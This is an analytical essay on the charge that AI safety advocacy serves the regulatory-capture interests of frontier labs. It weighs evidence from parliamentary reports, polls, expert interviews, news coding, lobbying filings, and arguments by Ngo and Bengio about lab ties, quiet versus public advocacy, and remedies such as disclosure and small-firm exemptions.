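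The committee also said that developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that suited them. Its examples were the Frontier Model Forum, led by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI Alliance, backed by Meta and IBM. Its members thought fears of human extinction were exaggerated and that the government had moved too far toward a narrow idea of safety. Although they also took the risk of capture seriously, they wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models because they considered it naive to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms.

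The committee reported "mounting concern" about capture and cited four witnesses: the Cambridge computer scientist Neil Lawrence, the open-technology group OpenUK, a company called Nquiring Minds, and Andreessen Horowitz, which warned of a "government-protected cartel." Wei and colleagues list the last three among accusers whose complaints seem to serve their own interests. The charge therefore reached Parliament partly because people who were already making it submitted evidence.

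The committee looked into conflicts of interest involving Ian Hogarth, the investor who led the government's AI taskforce. It said there was no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and the change in policy that followed. But it objected that the government had set no deadline for publicly confirming that he had dealt with his conflicts.

Ministers did little about the committee's wider warning. Computer Weekly reported that the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, complained to the technology secretary in a 2024 letter that the government had not acted to guard against capture in key public bodies. When the Lords debated the report that November, Lord Kamall, a Conservative member of the committee, warned about big firms lobbying for rules that hurt other companies (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, 2024).

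JD Vance made the charge as a U.S. senator at a Commerce Committee hearing in July 2024. He said he worried that the heads of big technology companies were talking up the dangers of AI, and that a law passed under pressure from them would help them instead of consumers. He repeated the argument as vice president at an AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) describes his speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes him as saying that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents in this space."

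Vance also told the Paris audience that when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, they should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. That's a good question about a particular rule, but Vance was arguing against AI regulation in general.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has made the argument at more length. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere, but says their warnings still give political cover to companies that want to raise their rivals' costs. It says these companies want protection from intense competition. The technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023.

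This shows why a lab might want capture, but R Street names no rule that a lab has obtained. Two of the proposals it blames on safety fears would hurt the labs badly. One would let the government seize the assets of companies believed to be developing superintelligent AI, and the other would pause data center construction nationwide. R Street's own remedy is private governance, in which insurers and bodies resembling credit-rating agencies vouch for AI models. Raters chosen and paid by the labs would have the same incentive to be lenient that Bullock saw in Anthropic's draft bill.

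By September 2026 the suspicion was common among investors and executives. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported for Axios that few people trusted the AI companies, or the safety groups that employ the companies' former staff and accept free use of their models. The investor Gavin Baker said that Dario Amodei was surely sincere in asking for regulation, but that it would also be good for Amodei's business. Baker's version of the charge, like LeCun's in 2023, doesn't require anyone to be lying. Bill Gurley, another investor, pointed out that a slowdown could freeze the leading labs' advantage.

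### The version from the left

Critics on the left also think that talk of extinction serves the AI companies, but they expect it to produce weak rules. In their view, warnings that a product might end the world also advertise its power, and officials who believe the warnings turn to the company for expertise and put off dealing with problems such as copyright infringement, bias and unreliable answers. The Lords committee quoted the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, as warning that dominant companies could distract policymakers "with far-off, improbable risks."

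Deepak P. of Queen's University Belfast argues in *AI Safety* (2024) that governments and corporations dominate the safety debate and that the debate may give exploitative AI "a veneer of safety." AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* makes a similar argument about 2024. That August, the US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which AI Now takes as a sign that the government had agreed to let industry expertise lead. But much of the industry fought California's SB 1047, which proposed legal duties.

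Warnings of catastrophe may well flatter the companies that issue them and still be true. The claim that they distract from other issues is easier to check, because if it is right, those issues must have lost attention. The Lords committee in Britain gave it some support when it concluded that the focus on high-stakes safety had pushed out more immediate priorities. The claim fits American state legislatures less well, since most of their AI bills in 2025 dealt with more ordinary subjects. The public doesn't seem distracted either. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,000 responses about AI in which 68% of people raised threats to privacy and civil rights.

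Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* argues that people who worry about present harms and people who worry about catastrophe share an opponent in the companies that lobby against rules addressing either concern. The failed federal moratorium of 2025 is a good example, because it would have blocked both kinds of rules.

### What polls have asked

Repetition of the charge by politicians and commentators does not show how many people believed it. Polls about fear of AI and trust in AI companies do not show this either, because someone can distrust OpenAI without thinking that its safety warnings are a way to get rid of competitors.

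A Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. These results don't show how many people believed the charge, because someone who thinks the labs have captured their regulators would probably give the same two answers as someone who thinks the companies are reckless and Congress is slow.

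In another Pew survey, of about 5,000 adults in June 2025, 57% rated the risks of AI to society as high, while 25% rated the benefits as high. The R Street Institute cites these figures as evidence of widespread worry. In a 2025 British survey cited by Birhane and colleagues, 72% of people wanted stronger regulation before they would feel comfortable with AI.

Those answers would be odd if most people had accepted Andreessen's version of the charge, because someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to rate it as high or to ask for more rules. The answers are consistent with the milder versions, since a person can fear AI, want it regulated and still suspect that the labs would write the regulations to suit themselves. None of these surveys asked a question that would measure belief in the charge, such as "Do AI companies warn about catastrophe in order to get rules that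 hurt their competitors?"

### Interviews with policy experts

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to find out what people close to policymaking had seen. They spoke with congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and think-tank experts, most of them American, and did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three mentioned companies using policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that the usual story of incumbents using regulation to keep out rivals applied. A think-tank executive said the labs weren't trying to build barriers to entry yet, because they hadn't turned their products into a successful business, though that soon changed. An economist said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion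 dollars.

A former congressional staffer described a subtler tactic, in which a large company asks lawmakers to require what it already does. The company avoids new spending, while its competitors have to catch up. California's SB 53 later came close to this.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important way companies influence policy, ahead of direct advocacy (13) and influence over academic research (10). Most of the messages they described were arguments against regulation. Companies told officials that rules would help China win an arms race, or that safety and innovation were opposites. According to one expert, executives who opposed regulation liked to say that engineers who really understand AI aren't afraid of it, a message that scaring officials about AI would undercut.

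Most of the 17 policy experts interviewed did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, although many were uneasy about how much influence companies had. The sample was small and the researchers picked it partly through their own contacts, so the interviews can't show what policy experts in general believed. The experts were also judging lobbying that mostly happens in private. They named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might have disagreed about whether a particular law was in the public interest.

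Wei was also a fellow at RAND, whose donors paid for the study, and the interviews began only weeks after Politico reported on RAND's part in drafting President Biden's executive order. This doesn't discredit the findings, but the study covers only influence by companies, so it doesn't test Senator Cruz's complaint that philanthropists and think tanks were the ones steering policy.

### Counting capture in news reports

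Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms that can enable it, including lobbying, private meetings, the hiring of former officials, and "ethics washing," in which a company poses as a guardian of safety while doing little about it. Two researchers read each article and marked the mechanisms they found, for a final count of 249 instances.

They collected the articles in two ways. Researchers had shared 25 of them in a private forum because they concerned capture. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters reports published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The two sets gave very different pictures:

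| | 25 articles shared by researchers | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms found | 79 | 170 |
| Average per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |

Lobbying appears often in the first set and hardly at all in the second, but neither figure measures how much lobbying took place. Reporters write about what is new and what they can find out, so they miss private meetings that nobody leaks.

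The labels also depended heavily on judgment. When the two readers of each article first compared their labels, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common in 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped the labels they couldn't agree on. That procedure is reasonable, but another team might well have reached a different total.

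The researchers also interpret capture very broadly. They found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles. One of the most common categories was evasion of existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. A company that copies books without permission may be breaking the law, but that isn't capture unless the company also gets officials to change the law or ignore the violation. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how far capture had gone or whether any mechanism changed a policy. A count of mechanisms is not enough to support their conclusion that policymakers should treat the problem as an emergency.

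The researchers grouped the arguments that companies and officials used into 11 recurring narratives. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16% of articles, and that it is red tape, in 15%. Others appealed to national interest, competitiveness or the burden of inconsistent rules. None of the 11 was a warning of catastrophe, even though one of the search periods covered Britain's 2023 summit, when talk of extinction was at its height. The researchers may have been less likely to count a plea for stricter rules as capture. Still, if the labs were mainly using fear to get their way, such warnings would probably be on the list.

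### Safety research as a case against binding rules

A company can also use safety work to argue against being regulated, a possibility that Yew and Judge (2025) examine in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. Both have ties to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on AI safety, so the criticism comes partly from inside the field. The legal scholar Tim Wu wrote in 2003 about people designing software to get around copyright law, and Yew and Judge apply his idea to the tools that AI companies present as protecting the public.

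They argue that evaluations, the tests that labs run for dangerous abilities, can work against regulation in a circle:

1. A lab promises to add safeguards if its tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level, and describes the tests as rigorous.
2. It tells legislators that the science of testing is still young, so binding rules would be premature.
3. It pays for more research on testing, which makes its voluntary promises look more scientific and a law less necessary.

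OpenAI and Anthropic have both made the second argument. In its 2024 letter about SB 1047, Anthropic called the youth of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." Yew and Judge also point out that Britain's AI institute, which tests the labs' models, often doesn't publish its results or disclose whether a company acted on them. The public then has to trust a private arrangement because a government body took part in it.

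Developers of open models get similar treatment. Google told the European Union in 2021 that open-source software was vital to innovation and should fall outside the AI Act, and the final law exempted much of it. The AI Alliance asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. A company can present its business model as a public service that deserves lighter rules whether it sells access to its models or gives them away.

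Yew and Judge describe what these tools can do for a company, but they don't show that any government dropped a rule because of them or claim that the tools fail to protect people. The science of testing was young in 2024, so Anthropic's argument was correct as well as convenient for the company. One way to tell whether a company is stalling is to see what it asks for as the science improves. Anthropic's record is mixed, since its leaked draft bill was weaker than its public proposals of June 2026.

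### The evidence that companies send to regulators

Scholars who study capture also worry about what they call information capture. Companies know far more about their technology than officials do, and can overwhelm an agency with technical material that only the companies can assess. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in the comments that people and organizations send to American federal agencies.

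The study collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, then removed short and duplicate ones, which left 2,664. It used language models to help extract every source the comments cited. Longer comments cite more sources, so it compared types of commenter at equal length. For a comment of average length, the results imply about 4 citations from a business, 7 from a trade association, 9 from a civil society group and 10 from a university. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

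The theory of information capture would predict nearly the opposite. The researchers add that the finding is hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking." They had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, but found no reliable difference. Just 38 organizations, including companies, universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

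But a lab's most valuable information may not come with a citation. If a company describes an unpublished test of its own model, an official has no other source for it and no easy way to check it. Tran and colleagues counted the sources commenters cited but didn't examine what commenters used them to argue. They also couldn't measure any effect on final rules, because many of the requests for information haven't led to a rule.

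Earlier research suggests that well-funded commenters, especially businesses, have more influence over federal rules than others. It also suggests that getting an agency's attention doesn't guarantee a change to the rule. A study of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that agencies left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time when they cited a comment.

### How much the companies spent on lobbying

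Companies with access to officials don't need to rely on public comments. Wei and colleagues cite the campaign group Public Citizen, according to which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023 and 85% of them worked for industry. The other 15% worked for all other groups, including unions, universities and safety groups. In Brussels that year, senior European Commission officials held 77% of their registered meetings about AI with industry.

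In their federal filings for 2024, OpenAI reported $1.76 million of lobbying and Anthropic $720,000, both sharp increases from 2023. Meta reported about $24 million, roughly ten times the two labs' combined total, although its figure covers every issue it lobbies on, including children's safety and privacy.

Lobbying totals also leave out large donations and advertising campaigns. Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in 2026, more than fifty times what it reported spending on lobbying in 2024, and none of that donation counts as lobbying by Anthropic. TechNet, a technology trade group, ran a $25 million advertising campaign about the benefits of AI.

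Federal forms require lobbyists to list the bills and subjects they worked on, but not which side they took. A company that lobbied to strengthen a safety bill and one that lobbied to defeat it could file nearly identical reports. Evidence of their positions has to come from letters, leaks and firsthand accounts. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations, which often speak for the largest companies, generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

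## Would lower-profile advocacy have escaped the charge?

The capture charge became common just as AI safety advocates became famous. In the spring of 2023 they went from writing papers and advising officials to signing open statements and testifying before the Senate, and within weeks Andreessen called them "Baptists and Bootleggers". Perhaps they would have met less suspicion if they had kept a lower profile.

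### Four kinds of advocacy

Advocates can work in public or quietly, and they can work for a lab or independently. There is a well-known case of each combination.

| | Tied to a lab | Independent of the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Altman's Senate testimony. Critics said he wanted a license to keep out rivals. He won goodwill in the Senate, but his proposal failed and critics still cite it. | Hinton and the groups seeking a pause. LeCun said Hinton was helping the labs without meaning to. This did little visible harm. |
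| Quiet | Anthropic's draft bill. Safety advocates said it served the company's interests. Anthropic lost some of their trust and promised to rewrite part of it. | The Horizon fellows and RAND. Critics said a hidden network was serving donors with a stake in the labs. Senator Cruz opened inquiries, but the work continued. |

Critics accused all four, so neither a low profile nor independence fully protected them. The scientists fared best. Bengio, who has made much the same case as Hinton, addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026 (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, on his website). The following month, he and Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

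Horizon also survived its exposure. By late 2025 it had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, the Washington Examiner found, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had recruited some too. But Horizon still faced the accusation, which now concerned limits on chip exports to China. Anthropic's trouble was different because its critics were people who usually took its side. Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company, long seen as the safety-promoting lab, "found itself on the defensive."

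One case of each kind isn't enough to establish what caused the differences. The independent column also includes groups with ties to Anthropic. RAND's president sat on the company's trust, and Horizon's main donor owned shares in it. Speaking up also sometimes hurt independent groups. The Midas Project couldn't find an insurer after OpenAI subpoenaed it.

### The argument for working quietly

Before 2023, hardly anyone accused safety advocates of regulatory capture. By then, Open Philanthropy had given nearly $100 million to Georgetown's technology center and taken a seat on OpenAI's board, but few people outside the field paid attention.

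Publicity gave opponents something to attack. Altman's request for a licensing agency let Americans for Prosperity write about a "regulatory moat" that same week, and the extinction statement let Ng blame Big Tech for the fear of extinction. Publicity also gave opponents a motive, because investors who might have ignored a think tank's paper had to take a demand seriously when senators seemed to like it.

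The problem with this argument is that much else changed at the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months AI was a valuable business, legislators were considering rules for it, and advocates had an audience they'd never had before. The release could have caused both the loud advocacy and the accusations. Before then, accusers would also have had little to point to, since the labs had few sales to protect and Congress had no licensing plan to debate. A fair test would need a place where AI became big business while its critics stayed quiet, and no such place exists.

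Advocates also cannot keep a low profile while asking for a law that binds rich companies, because legislatures publish their bills. Even if the sponsors of SB 1047 had never given an interview, Andreessen Horowitz would still have read the text and worked out what it would cost. Advocates can work quietly when they advise an agency or design a test.

The charge might even have been more convincing if the scientists Hinton and Bengio had said nothing in 2023, because the most prominent people warning about extinction would then have been the executives selling AI.

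### What happened when quiet work came out

On April 19, 2023, four weeks before Altman testified, a RAND scientist named Jeff Alstott emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He attached a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet."

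Politico printed that request in October, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. RAND's spokesperson said Alstott had wanted the plan kept private because it wasn't finished. That is believable, since people often ask colleagues not to share drafts. But the request looked terrible in an article about a hidden network. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told the reporter, "It's all kind of hidden."

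Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they didn't screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, but Politico also found a 2022 description of the fellowship that said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks." The same document said the program valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so it doesn't prove that anyone screened applicants. By the time of the article, Horizon's page about the program no longer included the wording, which made an ordinary statement of a donor's interests look like something to hide.

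Secrecy added to the charge but was not its basis. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, which "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further." She could have made the same objection to a plan published on RAND's front page, and people did make it to the plan Altman presented on live television.

Anthropic's draft leaked 17 days after its last edit. Working in private had hurt the company's reputation and also kept it from getting early outside feedback. If it had published the text first, people like Calvin and Bullock could have picked out the worst clauses before any congressional office received them.

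### Correcting for the cases nobody noticed

The Alstott email and the Anthropic draft are famous because they became public. Quiet work that stays private doesn't make the news, so a list of scandals will make quiet work look riskier than it is. Suppose advocates run 100 quiet projects and 20 public ones, and critics attack ten of each. Someone who studied only the attacked projects would conclude that the risk was equal, even though critics had attacked 10% of the quiet projects and 50% of the public ones.

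Nobody has made such a count for AI policy, but some low-profile work clearly drew much less suspicion. The best example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), voluntary guidelines for organizations that build or use AI. According to MeriTalk, Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 law, and NIST was due to publish the final version on January 26, 2023. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was also voluntary, but Congress had not asked for it. Six days before the framework was due, leaders of two House committees wrote to the White House with concerns about the Blueprint and complained of "conflicting guidance."

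Model evaluation has a more mixed history. In December 2023 the leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST about its new AI Safety Institute (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, 2023). DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) connected the letter to RAND's part in President Biden's executive order. The signatories were probably not against AI safety as such, since one of them, Jay Obernolte, later wrote the FRONTIER Act.

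By May 2025 the institute's work was much the same as before, but it had powerful supporters in Congress, who now had their own reason to want that work. In a letter published by the House China Committee (2025), the committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat urged the Commerce Department to give the institute a larger role, citing a "strong national security need" to understand China's progress.

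The evaluator METR also attracted little public suspicion for years. Sacks attacked its independence in 2026, after Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier lab. Similarly, Newsom's academic advisers wrote the report behind SB 53, but Sacks blamed Anthropic for state laws.

The work that escaped the charge had usually begun with a request from elected officials, and it restricted nobody. It was low-profile only because few people found it interesting, even though NIST published drafts of its framework and invited comments. Voluntary guidelines may avoid controversy because companies can ignore them, so this approach doesn't help much with advocates' larger aims.

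### Lab ties, open models and rich opponents

How loudly the advocates spoke may matter less than who paid them, what they asked for and whom it threatened.

Ties to a lab largely explain whom the critics name. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, yet Sacks accused Anthropic. LeCun accused three chief executives of lobbying but did not accuse Hinton, who had left Google. But lab ties don't explain why critics made the charge at all, because they also made it against advocates who had none. OpenAI's lawyers tried to find out whether a rival was funding groups that apparently hadn't received any of its money.

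Proposals that threatened open-weight models brought in a different set of critics. LeCun and Mozilla had little reason to object to a safety test for closed models, but rules that might end the open release of powerful models alarmed them. Without such proposals, fewer scientists would probably have backed the charge. It would still have existed, since the White House attacked SB 53 even though the bill places no special restrictions on open models.

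The accusation became so loud because Andreessen Horowitz had the money to publish essays, write to legislators and back a super PAC. No comparable opponent had reason to fear NIST's voluntary framework. But Raji and Venkatasubramanian, like the safety advocates who criticized Anthropic's draft, had no portfolio of start-ups to defend and objected because they thought the proposal they had read would benefit the wrong people.

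SB 53 and the NIST framework were both mild, and neither shut out open models, but only SB 53 drew a prominent accusation of capture. Unlike the framework, SB 53 was compulsory, had a lab's endorsement and faced opponents with money. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most, but it does suggest that a policy can draw the charge without banning open models.

### Ngo's argument about power

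Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking." He meant that it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples included raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, favoring people worried about AI risk for jobs and grants, recruiting students, and keeping research or model weights unpublished.

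Ngo thought the community did this more than most advocacy groups because it cared so much about effectiveness, felt that time was short and relied on a fairly uniform elite. Outsiders can't see motives, so they look at who would end up with more power. He considered this sensible, because people often invent arguments for power they already wanted.

Unlike the usual capture charge, his theory explains why a fellowship program could alarm people even when no lab was giving it orders. It also gives little support to working quietly. He listed placing allies in government and withholding information among the things that provoke a backlash, and he thought informing the public was much less likely to look like a grab for power. He also recommended helping decision-makers become competent in general, instead of favoring those who already worried about AI.

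In a later addition, Ngo wrote that the most important lesson might be to give up the idea that it's your job to "ensure" that things go well, because people who think that way will try to control everyone who might spoil the plan, and each backlash will make them want more control. When readers pressed him for specifics, he suggested that advocates deliberately leave about a fifth of the scenarios they worry about out of their proposals, because covering that last fifth causes most of the resistance. He also said that anyone who expects the danger to come from big labs or governments should basically ignore open models.

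Some readers thought Ngo's job at OpenAI undermined his argument, because the company was seeking far more power than any non-profit and would benefit if safety advocates had less. One compared him to a tobacco company employee advising people who worry about smoking, and said such an employee might still give good advice but ought to say where he works. Ngo added a note about his employer. He also replied that everyone already expects companies to seek power, which is true but doesn't make it less of a problem.

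Another objection was that asking a government to regulate AI doesn't give power to the person asking. Ngo replied that most proposed rules would let safety advocates decide which models are allowed. This fairly describes a licensing agency that hires its experts from a small community, but not SB 53, under which companies write their own safety plans and advocates have no role as judges.

Ngo believed, mostly from his own impressions, that attacks on open models had helped turn the "accelerationists," who want AI to advance as fast as possible, from an online joke into a political force. When asked for evidence, he said nothing clear came to mind. One reader replied that accelerationists would have fought any regulation. Both could be right if the accelerationists were always going to object but needed the open-source issue to attract allies.

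A later reviewer of the essay dismissed its advice as basically irrelevant, because any issue that becomes prominent in American politics will polarize the country unless the electoral system changes. On this view, advocates must choose between getting enough attention to pass laws and avoiding a partisan fight. The choice has been less stark so far, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws and the FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party.

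SB 53 is the closest test of Ngo's approach. It left many dangers uncovered and gave nobody the power to stop a model. Sacks still called its main corporate supporter a fearmonger, but by then the bill had passed the state Senate unanimously and become law. Meta called it a positive step. Modest proposals may still draw the charge, but they seem more likely to succeed despite it.

### Bengio's call to leave the labs

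Bengio wants safety advocates to be more independent, but not quieter. On October 8, 2026, he published an open letter to researchers at frontier labs, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Several had already left, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) covered his resignation and reported that key staff still at Anthropic had publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing toward catastrophe.

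In the letter, Bengio (2026) admitted that he had played down the dangers of his own research for years, because he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. ChatGPT made that impossible. He accepted that people inside the labs have a real reason to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that the labs' safety work wasn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

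This bears on accusations of capture, though it isn't about avoiding them, because the usual defense of working at a lab is that it brings influence. Hashim notes that Anthropic has long held that leading in AI gives it a voice in Washington, which it can use to argue for adequate rules. Eight days after Bengio's letter, the leaked draft showed what Anthropic had been asking for there. Hashim thought it made the company's safety-first pitch "ring hollow."

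If the worried employees left, critics could no longer say that a lab paid their salaries, but they could easily find another objection. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR, explained in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Benton saw the move as a step to independence, but Sacks had already complained that METR was entangled with Anthropic's staff, and he would see another former employee there as further proof of those ties.

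Leaving also has drawbacks. The July petition for tools to slow AI carried weight because more than 1,200 lab employees had signed it. If everyone willing to sign such a petition resigned, the remaining staff would be less inclined to object, and the labs might take worse positions on legislation.

Bengio's alternative is LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. It answers to no shareholders, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He says it has a plan to secure billions more. LawZero is independent of the labs, but it still has an interest in regulation, because an organization that builds a safer kind of AI would benefit from a law requiring one. A determined critic could call LawZero a future bootlegger, with about as much evidence as critics had when they made that charge against Dan Hendrycks over Gray Swan.

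Another problem is that the labs have adopted the scientists' message, which scientists can't prevent even if they refuse the labs' money. Bengio wrote that at the Security Council, Altman and Amodei gave speeches "very similar" to his own.

### Disclosure, independence and exemptions

David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from." Open Philanthropy and Horizon already disclosed a good deal, and the reporters used it. For example, they took the employment history of Senator Blumenthal's fellow from Horizon's website. Disclosure therefore won't prevent an accusation and may supply the material for one. But it lets other people check the accusation, and it means nobody can add a charge of concealment.

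Disclosure would work better where the influence happens. A staffer who receives a memo on licensing shouldn't have to search a website to learn that a donor with shares in Anthropic helped fund the writer's employer. The writer could easily disclose this in a line at the top of the memo.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wanted to go further and bar fellows from issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Applied strictly, that rule would stop AI fellows from working on AI. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that offices need technical staff partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them, and Congress hasn't hired enough of its own. A narrower rule could bar fellows only from working on bills that would noticeably affect a company in which their funder holds shares.

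Complete financial independence is harder to achieve. The Center for AI Safety isn't a lab, but it received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in the year before its extinction statement. A realistic standard might be that no group relies so heavily on money from a lab, or from anyone with a large stake in one, that it couldn't afford to oppose that funder. Public First Action would have trouble meeting that standard after Anthropic's $40 million.

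Exempting small developers is the only one of these remedies that changes what a rule does. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that rules with such an exemption would burden only the richest companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and so help smaller developers compete. Venkatasubramanian disagreed, saying that any limit on who may do "risky" work would give today's leaders an advantage. They were describing different rules. Levine is right about a reporting duty that start-ups don't have, while Venkatasubramanian is right about a license that every serious challenger would eventually need.

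Exempting small firms won't silence critics, and neither will opposing licensing, the kind of rule that draws the most suspicion. In June 2023 Anthropic's Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners," and two years later Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture over a law that required no license and spared small firms its heaviest duties. But Amodei could answer by pointing to the exemption, which anyone could check in the text of the law. Altman had no such text to point to in 2023 when he promised the Senate that small companies would be left alone.
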